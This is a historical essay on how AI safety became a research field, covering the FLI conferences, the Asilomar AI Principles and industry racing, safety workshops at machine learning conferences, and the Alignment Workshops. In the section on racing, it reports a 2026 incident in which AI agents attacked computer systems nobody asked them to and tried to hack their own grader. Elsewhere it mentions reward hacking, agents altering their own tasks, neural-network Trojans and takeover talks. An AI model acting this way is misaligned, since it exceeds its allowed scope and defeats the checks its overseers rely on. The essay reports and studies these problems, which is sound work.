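Deep learning was also improving quickly, which Karnofsky gives as another reason he changed his view. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) credits both Bostrom's book and the conference for the growing interest, and adds that MIRI had seen signs of it in 2014 and already planned to hire. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) points to the book's "outsized" effect. These causes were connected, since Russell and Tegmark helped write the warning of May 2014 and then helped organise the conference, where Bostrom spoke.

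Several things that people associate with the conference would probably have happened without it. The AAAI workshop took place within a month, so its organisers must have planned it beforehand. Stanford had already announced its study. MIRI wrote up its research agenda for the conference, but most of the problems in it came from the earlier workshops. Open Philanthropy was moving toward AI risk before FLI invited anyone, and the conference may have sped that up by some months.

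Of the changes that followed the conference, the grants competition is the most likely to have depended on it. Musk was already rich and worried about AI, so he might well have given money to somebody anyway. But FHI and MIRI were so small that they could hardly have absorbed $10 million. To spend that much on university research, Musk needed professors willing to apply and a list of problems that academics recognised as their own. Soares thought Musk gave because he was impressed by how quickly researchers were taking up the problem. This account is second-hand, but it fits the timing.

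Open Philanthropy's understanding is that an official at the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of computer science, also contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then pressed the agency to include wording similar to FLI's in a call for proposals, which can reach researchers who have never heard of FLI.

It is less clear that FLI needed a private meeting to get signatures for its first letter. In July 2015 it launched another letter, against autonomous weapons, at the IJCAI conference without holding a retreat beforehand. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed, including LeCun, Norvig and Demis Hassabis. But by then FLI had the contacts and reputation it had gained in January. The first letter was harder to get signed, because a professor asked by email would not have known who else would sign.

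The conference's role in OpenAI's founding is harder to judge. Two of the founders, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, attended it eleven months before OpenAI began, but there is no good evidence that it led to the founding. The usual account starts with a dinner in California in the summer of 2015.

In the organiser's newsletter to supporters, Conn made a larger claim for the conference, that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand and that by the end essentially everyone there had signed the letter. The first half is a fair description of the profession, since Open Philanthropy also found that mainstream computer scientists had paid the subject little attention, but many of the people at the conference had been thinking about safety for years. Sceptics could sign the letter without changing their minds, so the signatures don't show that anyone was persuaded. FHI had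 handed out questionnaires at its Oxford meetings, and FLI could have tested its claim by doing the same on the first evening and again on the last morning.

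## What did the 2017 Asilomar conference agree, and did its principles change conduct?

FLI held its second large conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had agreed on rules for a risky new technique in 1975. FLI used the same method as the biologists, inviting experts to a retreat in the hope that they would agree on a text. The 1975 meeting is the usual example of scientists restraining themselves, so it is a good standard for judging FLI's.

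### The biologists' meeting of 1975

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine DNA from a monkey virus that carries tumour genes with DNA from a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that his colleague Robert Pollack worried the tumour genes might get into bacteria and then into laboratory workers. Berg couldn't be certain his staff would be safe, so he put off the experiment. Other laboratories continued their work, and by the summer of 1973 one team had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*.

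In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues to stop some of this work until an international meeting had assessed the hazards. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, they meant experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium.

The meeting lasted four days in February 1975. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, count 140 scientists, and other counts run from 134 to 150. A few lawyers and at least 16 journalists also attended. The meeting concluded that research should resume under strict rules, although some well-known participants spoke out against this. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in July 1976.

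The guidelines gave biologists fairly detailed instructions. They set four levels of physical containment. The lowest, P1, required only ordinary good practice in microbiology. A P3 laboratory had to keep its air pressure below that of the surrounding building, and a P4 laboratory needed airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. A separate scale covered the bacteria. For work at level EK2, biologists had to use a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required confirming this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

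In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) looked back on the 1975 Asilomar meeting, which they had helped to organise. By 1995, scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health, and officials had relaxed the rules so far that most of the work was unregulated. Berg and Singer were judging their own achievement, but their main claim, that scientists obeyed strict rules while the danger was still uncertain, is well supported.

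### How FLI drafted the principles

Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists nearly 160 attendees at FLI's conference, about twice as many as in San Juan. Blue and Hogan's figure of more than 1,000 must be a mistake. Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis gave talks. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, sat on panels. Amodei had also joined Yudkowsky on a panel about what could go wrong with AGI, at a workshop for FLI's grant winners just before the conference.

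FLI again protected speakers' privacy by posting recordings only with their approval. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a participant's account, also mentions a policy that discouraged reporting who said what.

The principles were a much larger drafting exercise than the 2015 letter. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) sets out the steps:

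1. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, and compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage it.
2. They looked for overlaps and condensed the list into a set of draft principles.
3. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the set heavily in response.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the drafts. They improved some, added several new ones, and in several cases wrote rival versions of the same principle.
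5. The organisers surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle, and kept only those that at least 90% supported.

Attendees approved 23 principles. The Future of Life Institute's account gives only the final wordings, so we can't trace how a principle changed between drafts or see which words lost it votes.

### What the principles say

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists the principles in full, in three groups. The first five concern research and recommend funding for work on beneficial AI, better contact between researchers and policymakers, and a culture of trust. The fifth, "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

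The next 13 principles are about ethics and values. One is that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. Another is that a system that takes part in a court's decision should give an explanation that a competent person can check. Others deal with privacy, shared prosperity, human control and an arms race in autonomous weapons.

The last five principles concern what FLI called "longer-term issues". "Capability Caution" says that, without a consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Another requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth. The final principle says that people should develop superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for the benefit of all humanity, not one state or organisation.

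These last five principles went well beyond the 2015 open letter. In 2017, at least 90% of a group that included many leading AI researchers accepted a text that named superintelligence, existential risks and self-improving AI. FLI had chosen the group, so their agreement doesn't show what the profession as a whole thought. But FLI had also chosen the guests in San Juan, and the letter from that meeting was worded much more cautiously.

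### What a 90% rule selects for

About 160 people voted, so 16 objectors could block a draft. There were enough employees of Google, DeepMind and OpenAI to do this by themselves, and probably enough researchers who considered talk of superintelligence a distraction. A principle therefore had to be acceptable to almost every faction.

One principle that FLI adopted was, roughly, that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting back on safety standards when they compete, and it is unclear what would count as breaking it. A stricter rule might have been that no company may shorten its safety tests because a rival is about to release a product. Company staff might have hesitated to promise this on their employers' behalf, and academics would have asked which tests it meant, since the industry had no standard ones. The vaguer wording avoids both objections.

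Two signatories supported the Capability Caution principle, but the comments FLI published from them suggest very different research priorities. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the principle because scientists shouldn't make unjustified assumptions. But it bothered him that the principle seemed to imply superhuman AI was an urgent danger, since he was much more worried about job losses and terrorists. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took it to mean that safety researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that.

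FLI knew the wording was loose. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre told Gizmodo in 2017 that he hoped people would interpret the principle on beneficial intelligence "in many ways", because what mattered was that developers thought about benefit at all. This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, said norms can work without legal penalties, noting that the United States largely avoids anti-personnel landmines although it never joined the treaty against them. But it is much harder to tell whether a company has cooperated enough to avoid cutting corners than whether an army has laid a landmine.

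### Signatures, resolutions and later letters

More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by the end of January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). The total is now 5,720. The State of California's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) lists 1,797 of these signatories, or 31%, as AI or robotics researchers. It describes all the others as leaders in government, industry and academia, which probably overstates their standing, since FLI's website invites any visitor to sign.

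It was California's second resolution in support of the principles, after one the legislature passed unanimously in August 2018. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) acknowledges that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations", but describes the vote as a welcome step toward norms against "dangerous race dynamics". But Kevin Kiley, the assemblyman who led the effort, promoted it partly as a way to help reinforce California's competitive edge in AI.

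Governments, companies and charities published many more sets of AI principles over the next few years. Blue and Hogan credit Asilomar, one of the earliest, with helping to set the agenda for them. That may be right, but similar wording is weak evidence of influence, because FLI had built its own list from earlier reports. The engineers' association IEEE, a Stanford committee and the White House had already worked on guidelines. Someone using the same reports in 2018 could have written much the same list without reading FLI's.

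FLI held a sequel, Beneficial AGI 2019, in Puerto Rico in January 2019. The title had moved from AI in general to AGI.

FLI's later letters are the clearest use of the principles, and also show its disappointment with them. In March 2023 it called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. FLI quoted the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources", and complained that this wasn't happening. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures. In 2025 FLI went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 106,000 people have signed that statement. Both texts call for something that a company would visibly have to do or not do, which the 2017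 principles mostly avoided.

### Did the signatories avoid a race?

Race Avoidance is easier to test than most of the principles, because people who attended Asilomar went on to run the leading companies. FLI lists Musk and Hassabis as signatories and says that research leaders at OpenAI also endorsed the principles. Altman and Amodei attended, but that doesn't show that they signed. By 2026 all four led competing developers: Musk at SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI company xAI, Hassabis at Google DeepMind, Altman at OpenAI, and Amodei at Anthropic, which he co-founded after leaving OpenAI.

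In 2017 Aguirre hoped the Partnership on AI, a new industry body, would be a place where competing companies could share information. Their conduct since then looks much more like a race. Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and less than four months later announced xAI, which set out to catch up with the leaders. Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, describes the companies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* as being in "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Amodei (2026), one of the industry's leaders, largely agrees, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is "very real".

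Amodei thinks he has found something that counteracts it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This may well work for practices that are easy to copy and visible to recruits. But it depends on companies competing over safety, whereas the principle was that they should cooperate. Amodei also admits that it works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

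Companies sometimes held back on their own. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, also notes that Anthropic had gone back and forth on whether slowing down alone was worthwhile. If one company waits and the others don't, it loses ground and someone else builds the most advanced model. Cooperation was supposed to solve this problem.

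On 12 September 2026, at 10 a.m. Eastern time, Amodei published an essay saying that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models. Musk publicly agreed at 11 a.m. ("Dario is right"), followed by Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m., according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build the next generation of AI, including at Anthropic. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei wrote that milder incidents had happened across the industry. These incidents don't prove that anyone cut corners, since careful companies have accidents too. But he also argued that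 companies needed to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had done so. He probably would not have needed to say this if the fifth principle had been working. His first reason also casts doubt on the principle on self-improving AI, because nine years after Asilomar, companies had begun to build such systems and Amodei was still proposing limits on them.

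On 30 November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside each company, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop its successor. The same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the eleven weeks since September had brought a voluntary accord at the White House, but no new laws or real enforcement. They quote Amodei's view that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

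Critics doubted the motives behind all this. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. In September Sacks had dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic has since slowed a little, pushing back its release schedule and delaying the start of training for its next model by six weeks. That is a real disadvantage for a company in a race, and it counts against the most cynical reading. But the delay is very short by the standards of Lifland (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026), who thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

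The principle failed to restrain the leading companies. The race might have been worse without it, but there isn't much sign of that. Amodei dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, before the conference. The principle also did little to embarrass anyone. None of the three Axios articles by Berkowitz and by VandeHei and Allen mentions Asilomar, although a 2017 signature was an obvious thing to hold against Musk or Hassabis. The reporters may not have thought of it, but if they had, they would have had trouble saying exactly which promise either man had broken.

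### Why the biologists' rules held

The NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research in the United States, so a biologist who ignored the guidelines risked losing the laboratory's funding. Biologists were also already used to taking direction from NIH committees. FLI had no such power over AI companies. Its grants went mostly to academics, while Google and OpenAI got their money from customers and investors, who had no reason to withhold it if a company broke a principle.

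The biologists had also kept to one hazard, that an altered microbe might escape and make people ill. Berg thought the meeting succeeded because it stuck to plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. He and Singer say the organisers deliberately left out the ethics of genetic engineering, partly for lack of time and partly because its use in people was still speculative. Critics have called that choice undemocratic, but it made agreement easier. FLI's list covers a much wider range of subjects, from courtroom evidence to the fate of humanity.

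Because the NIH was dealing with a single hazard, it could also write rules that people could check. A visitor can see whether a laboratory has an airlock, and a technician can count how many bacteria survive. Under the Asilomar principle on value alignment, designers should build highly autonomous systems so that their goals "can be assured to align with human values". Nobody in 2017 had a test for that, and methods for checking a model's goals are still imperfect.

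Timing also mattered. The biologists paused their research before they met, so anyone who wanted to resume work had a reason to agree on rules. AI research never stopped, and FLI did not ask for a pause until six years after its conference. The biologists' rules were also easier to keep, because the danger turned out to be tiny and the NIH relaxed its guidelines before they could burden anyone much. Biotechnology was not yet a large industry either. When veterans of the 1975 conference met at Asilomar again in 2000 with philosophers, lawyers and officials, they concluded that the original model no longer suited their own field, in part because commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. AI research already involved such interests in 2017.

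Amodei's 2026 proposals would supply much of what the principles lacked. Evaluators with the same access as employees could check what a company does and measure whether it waits 60 to 90 days. A government able to block training would have at least as much power over companies as the NIH had over biologists. The analogy is weaker abroad, because the NIH's counterparts in other countries issued similar guidelines, whereas Amodei warns that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese companies.

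Other organisers have since used the Asilomar name. On 8 and 9 April 2026, more than 100 experts met at Asilomar for a conference on AI in nuclear and biological security, which FLI did not run. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) lists the seven principles that resulted. Some are more definite than most of FLI's. Under one, AI systems must not "initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause the use of nuclear weapons", and military and civilian authorities must be able to audit any system that helps with such decisions. The conference's secretariat adopted the text itself after listening to the experts, so it did not need wording that 90% of them would accept. But nobody outside the meeting can tell how many of the experts agree with the text, which also names no one to enforce it.

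## How did safety become a workshop subject at NeurIPS, ICML and other machine learning conferences?

FLI brought researchers to San Juan and Asilomar for several days to talk about AI risk. Reaching researchers at conferences they already attend is much cheaper, and from 2015 people worried about AI organised more and more sessions at the major ones. The three main machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (NIPS until 2018), ICML and ICLR. AAAI and IJCAI cover AI more broadly.

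### How a co-located workshop works

The host conference supplies the rooms and thousands of potential visitors, and the workshop's organisers do nearly everything else. They start by writing a proposal. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) allowed three pages for the plan and two for the organisers' credentials. Applicants had to list their speakers, estimate attendance and explain why the field needed this workshop now. Reviewers assess the proposals, and the conference's workshop chairs choose which to accept.

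The successful organisers then put out a call for papers. In 2026 the suggested submission deadline was 29 August, and organisers had to announce decisions by 29 September, which left them a month to get three reviews of each paper. The workshop is a day of talks, posters and panels.

NeurIPS workshop papers are "non-archival", meaning they don't appear in any proceedings. Authors can therefore present half-finished work and submit a better version to a conference or journal later. This makes it much less risky for a doctoral student to work on an odd subject, although a workshop paper also does less for the student's career than a conference or journal paper.

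Workshops also let organisers choose reviewers who understand the subject. In *Strengthening Subcommunities*, Peng, Forde and colleagues (2022) argue that new kinds of research do badly at the main conferences because reviewers from other areas judge them by old criteria. If a paper is about whether a robot would resist being switched off, a reviewer who works on image recognition may ask which accuracy record it beats, whereas the organisers of a safety workshop can choose reviewers who think the question is worth studying. Peng and colleagues point out that AI fairness and machine learning for healthcare both started in workshops and now have their own conferences.

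One drawback of workshops is that sympathetic reviewers may let weak papers through, so acceptance is weaker evidence of quality to outsiders. But getting a workshop approved has become harder. NeurIPS accepted 63 of 106 proposals (59%) in 2022, according to *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022). For 2026, it accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals (22%; NeurIPS, 2026), and ICML accepted 44 of 247 (18%; ICML, 2026).

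### From superintelligence to robustness

A few weeks after the Puerto Rico conference, the AI researcher Toby Walsh organised the first International Workshop on AI, Ethics, and Society at the AAAI's 2015 conference. Max Tegmark spoke at the workshop, and Conn writes that Stuart Russell spoke to about 500 people at the conference about the long-term future of AI. In 2018 the AAAI and the ACM, a large society for computer scientists, launched a full conference with the same name, usually shortened to AIES. It covers subjects such as discrimination, privacy and law as well as alignment.

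Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, recalled in *Machine Learning Futures 1* (2016) that researchers working on speech and object recognition found Elon Musk's talk of "summoning the demon" ridiculous. But at the NIPS 2014 banquet, Lawrence and a few colleagues agreed that they should join the debate, because otherwise someone else would speak for them. The 2015 organisers revived an old format, the symposium, for large questions that interested many attendees. One of the three symposia they chose was "Algorithms Among Us", on the social effects of machine learning.

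The symposium took place on 10 December 2015 and lasted six hours, including dinner. According to the programme in CSER's *NIPS 2015* (2015), the afternoon dealt with economics, law and whether human-level AI was possible. In the evening Nick Bostrom spoke, followed by Percy Liang of Stanford on how hard it is to specify what an AI should do. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng then joined them on a panel about which research was worth starting now. FLI co-sponsored and helped organise the event. The organisers also appealed to researchers' self-interest, warning that machine learning had to take part in the public debate "so as not to become the victim of it", as they thought genetic engineering had. Bostrom was therefore given a place at NIPS partly because researchers worried about their field's reputation, and many of them still thought his fears were far-fetched.

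Later workshops had more ordinary titles. Jacob Steinhardt's 2016 workshop at ICML, which he partly funded with his FLI grant, was called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", and another with the same name took place at NIPS that December. "In the wild" means outside the laboratory, where conditions may differ from those in training. That same summer, Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and four others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discusses accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody instructed it to avoid doing so. Researchers could study such problems on existing systems and report numerical results, which made the work much easier to publish than arguments about superintelligence.

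From 2019 the AAAI conference hosted a workshop called SafeAI, and IJCAI hosted a similar one called AISafety. Both published formal proceedings, unlike NeurIPS workshops. Richard Mallah of FLI was one of the eight editors of IJCAI's 2022 volume, *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022* (Pedroza, Chen and colleagues, 2022). Much of the research was close to conventional safety engineering. dblp's list for SafeAI 2022 includes papers on the effects of compressing an image-recognition network and on keeping a learning agent away from dangerous actions. SafeAI's organisers wanted to bring short-term and long-term perspectives together, and they knew this could cause friction. In their opening remarks, they warned that it was "probably possible to harshly criticise any paper here today" and asked people to be constructive (SafeAI, 2022).

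### The dilution complaint

The best figures on this mixture come from ICLR, which held its first workshops on particular topics in 2019. Viktoriya Krakovna of FLI helped to organise one called Safe ML to bring together people working on near-term and long-term safety. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, describes how the organisers divided the subject:

- Specification is about defining what the system is for. It includes side effects, fairness, and reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.
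- Robustness is about building systems that still work when conditions change or someone attacks them.
- Assurance is about monitoring and controlling a system once it is running, for example by understanding its inner workings or being able to interrupt it.

All three apply to a spam filter as well as to a superintelligence, so researchers who disagreed about the future could submit to the same workshop. About 100 people came. Of the 35 accepted papers, 14 were about adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a network. Another 16 covered other near-term subjects, and only five were about long-term safety or value alignment.

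People concerned mainly with existential risk could reasonably complain that this had diluted the subject. Fourteen per cent is a small share for a workshop that set out to join two communities, and the main conferences already accepted papers on adversarial examples. Two years earlier, Open Philanthropy had worried that academics would relabel their existing research as safety. Someone at the workshop also cautioned that near-term and long-term problems may look alike but need different solutions.

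But the five long-term papers did benefit from appearing alongside work on adversarial examples. A workshop that took only long-term papers might have struggled to fill a day. One of the five, by David Krueger and colleagues, gives the example of a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. The robot could make its predictions more accurate by waking the owner early every morning. The paper shows learning agents changing their own task in a similar way, and how to prevent it. People who had come to hear about adversarial examples could readily understand this, because an agent that games its reward has, in effect, found an adversarial example for the reward function.

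### The 2022 workshop and its prizes

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) reorganised the subject again, into four problems "ready for research". Robustness means withstanding hazards, monitoring means identifying them, and alignment means steering machine learning systems. The fourth, "external safety", means reducing hazards from how people deploy these systems. Hendrycks told the Alignment Newsletter that the paper was for machine learning researchers, that over a third of them should be working on safety, and that the way to get there was to suggest problems that would gradually build support.

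The following year Hendrycks's new nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, ran the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS. The announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022), uses nearly the same four headings. It says the workshop was, to the organisers' knowledge, the first at a top machine learning conference to "emphasize and explicitly discuss" existential risks. Bostrom had spoken on the subject at NIPS seven years earlier, but at a symposium on the effects of machine learning in general.

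The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for researchers who explained how their work related to existential risk and engaged with existing arguments about it. This was a clever answer to the dilution problem, because it gave someone with a paper on robustness a reason to read those arguments. But it was also easy to exploit, since a team could write the paper it had already planned and add an appendix about existential risk.

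### What the Center for AI Safety thought its events were worth

The Center also ran two other projects at the 2022 conference, a social event and a competition. NeurIPS (2022) describes the social event as a semi-structured meetup for people interested in safety. Competitors tried to detect Trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a neural network shows only under certain conditions. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), published in July of that year, presents a cost-effectiveness model of all three projects.

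The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. The number of QARYs one participant produces is

QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) k(t) dt

*s* is the value of the person's job relative to a scientist's, and *a* is their ability. At each time *t* over a 60-year career, *h* is the amount of research they do, *r* is its relevance and *p* is their productivity. The factor *d* discounts later work, and *k* is the chance that they are still in AI. A programme's benefit is the difference between the total with the programme and the total without it.

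For example, suppose an event for 100 average scientists gives each a 1% chance of spending a whole career on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Ignoring discounts, each scientist adds 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs, and the event adds 60.

The modellers counted a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or a doctoral student as a tenth of a scientist. They treated work on Trojans as ten times as relevant as work on adversarial robustness, and discounted the value of research by 20% for each year of delay. For comparison, they also evaluated two grants, both to people ten times as able as the average researcher.

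| Programme | Cost | Added QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| A scientist working on Trojans for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| A doctoral student working on Trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social event does so well mostly because it was cheap. It cost about $15 a head, which implies around 350 attendees. For the total to reach 150 QARYs, the event must have led each attendee to add an average of more than five months of research, even after the heavy discount for later work. That is a lot to expect from one social event, though it could be right if a few professors changed direction.

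The weakest assumption is how much people changed their research afterwards. The modellers asked people with experience of the programmes what they believed, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent. They did not survey participants before and after, and they admitted that their method was not robust. They wrote that most of the inputs came from "a short moment of thought". They also calculated that switching between two plausible views about which research is relevant could change a programme's estimated benefit more than a thousandfold. They estimated that the workshop was only about 19 times better value than funding a scientist, so even that ranking could easily be wrong.

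The model is more useful as a record of what the Center's staff and advisers believed. They did not expect people who entered papers in the workshop to do much more relevant work for it than they otherwise would have. They hoped for a small shift in later years, partly because of the existential risk prizes. They also estimated that cutting the prizes by $75,000 would lose less than a third of the benefit. So the organisers thought the workshop mattered mainly as a way to influence people, and had modest hopes for the papers. The modellers suggested a better test, which is to compare participants' research before and after the workshop with that of similar people who didn't take part. This should be feasible, since researchers publish much of their work.

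The competition ran again in 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023) reports that over 125 teams took part and that the competition now had a track on attacking language models to find their weaknesses.

### Did workshops lead the main programme?

*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) reported that safety workshops had become regular events at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI by 2021, but that the field still had no independent conference. In 2017, fairness researchers had already turned their workshop into the conference now called FAccT. Safety researchers later started their own meetings, but much of their work appeared in the main programmes of the large conferences.

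The evidence that workshops came first is mixed. AAAI's calls for papers fit the idea, since its 2023 conference had a special track on safe and robust AI, four years after the first SafeAI workshop, and its 2025 conference added one on AI alignment. By then, however, ChatGPT had given every AI conference a reason to be interested in safety. Christiano and Leike's 2017 paper on human preferences had gone straight into the main programme at NIPS, and research on adversarial examples was well established there before the Safe ML workshop accepted 14 papers on it.

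A yearly count of safety papers in the main programme depends heavily on how safety is defined. All of the papers at Krakovna's workshop counted as safety papers under the organisers' definition, but a seventh would count if the definition covered only long-term work.

Mechanistic interpretability, the subfield that studies how a trained neural network computes its answers, had its first academic workshop at ICML in July 2024. In the announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), co-organiser Neel Nanda called the workshop a "lagging indicator" of the field's legitimacy. He was right about the order of events, since the main programme of ICLR 2023 had already included his paper on how a small network learns a form of arithmetic.

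Mechanistic interpretability was already a large subfield by the time it got a workshop. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received more than 140 papers in its first year, four times as many as Safe ML had accepted in 2019. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for the third workshop, that over 600 people attended the second, at NeurIPS in 2025.

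A change in the submission rules also shows how close the workshop and the main programme have become. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) turned away papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted, but its call for papers two years later, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), welcomed papers from ICML's main programme. Researchers in the subfield no longer needed a workshop to get published, but they still wanted to meet. The 2026 organisers planned a debate between people with "pragmatic" and "ambitious" aims for interpretability, which is hard to do through separate paper presentations.

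Workshops probably did more for long-term safety research in 2015 and 2016, when few reviewers took it seriously, than for interpretability. Existential risk has not become a standard workshop subject, at least by name. None of the 102 workshops that NeurIPS accepted for 11–13 December 2026 mentions it or superintelligence in its title. Two titles include the word "safety", one of them about child safety, and four are about interpreting AI models or agents. Other organisers chose narrower problems, such as how to verify AI agents or secure language models. ICML (2026) hosted a workshop in July to introduce "the AI safety community" to people who work on policy and social good. Its organisers said safety researchers often focus on what a single model can do, and wanted them to think more about what happens when whole populations use it.

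## Why did the field start its own research conferences?

In 2021, Dean and colleagues remarked that AI safety had no independent conference. The closest thing to one was a yearly retreat run by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Five years later, the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, founded in 2022, was running a series called the Alignment Workshops, an international association was holding a yearly conference, and theorists had their own small meetings.

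Workshops at NeurIPS or ICML remained useful, but they are open to anyone who has registered for the conference. Organisers who wanted to choose their guests, or to get employees of rival companies talking without a large audience, needed a separate meeting.

### The Alignment Workshops

The first Alignment Workshop took place in San Francisco in February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *Alignment Workshop Talks*, researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University organised it for 80 leading machine learning researchers. The programme looks like an attempt to persuade people who were undecided. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI opened with "Confronting the Possibility of AGI", Paul Christiano explained how misaligned AI could take over, and Dan Hendrycks surveyed problems that newcomers could work on. Some of the guests then gave short talks,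 including the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wanted researchers to focus on the medium term.

FAR.AI hosted the later workshops. According to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), it aimed to teach machine learning researchers about safety and help them find collaborators. The series therefore began as outreach, and five of the eight workshops took place alongside a major machine learning conference, where many of these researchers already were.

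| Date | Place | Participants | Nearby conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27–28 February 2023 | San Francisco | 80 | None |
| 10–11 December 2023 | New Orleans | 149 | NeurIPS |
| 21 July 2024 | Vienna | 129 | ICML |
| 24–25 October 2024 | Santa Cruz, California | 160 | None |
| 23 April 2025 | Singapore | Over 150 | ICLR |
| 1–2 December 2025 | San Diego | Over 300 | NeurIPS |
| 2–3 March 2026 | London | Over 200 | None |
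| 6 July 2026 | Seoul | Nearly 200 | ICML |

Attendance has more than doubled since 2023, but it peaked in San Diego. In *AI in 2025*, Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, called that workshop the largest yet. The Alignment Workshop series may also be giving way to other events. In mid-November 2026, FAR.AI's page *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment* listed only two upcoming events, both conferences on AI policy.

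Government staff now regularly take part. In London, two officials from the European Union's AI Office explained how the office was applying the rules for the most advanced models, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). The Seoul workshop had speakers from the British and Korean AI safety institutes, OpenAI, Alibaba and two Chinese universities.

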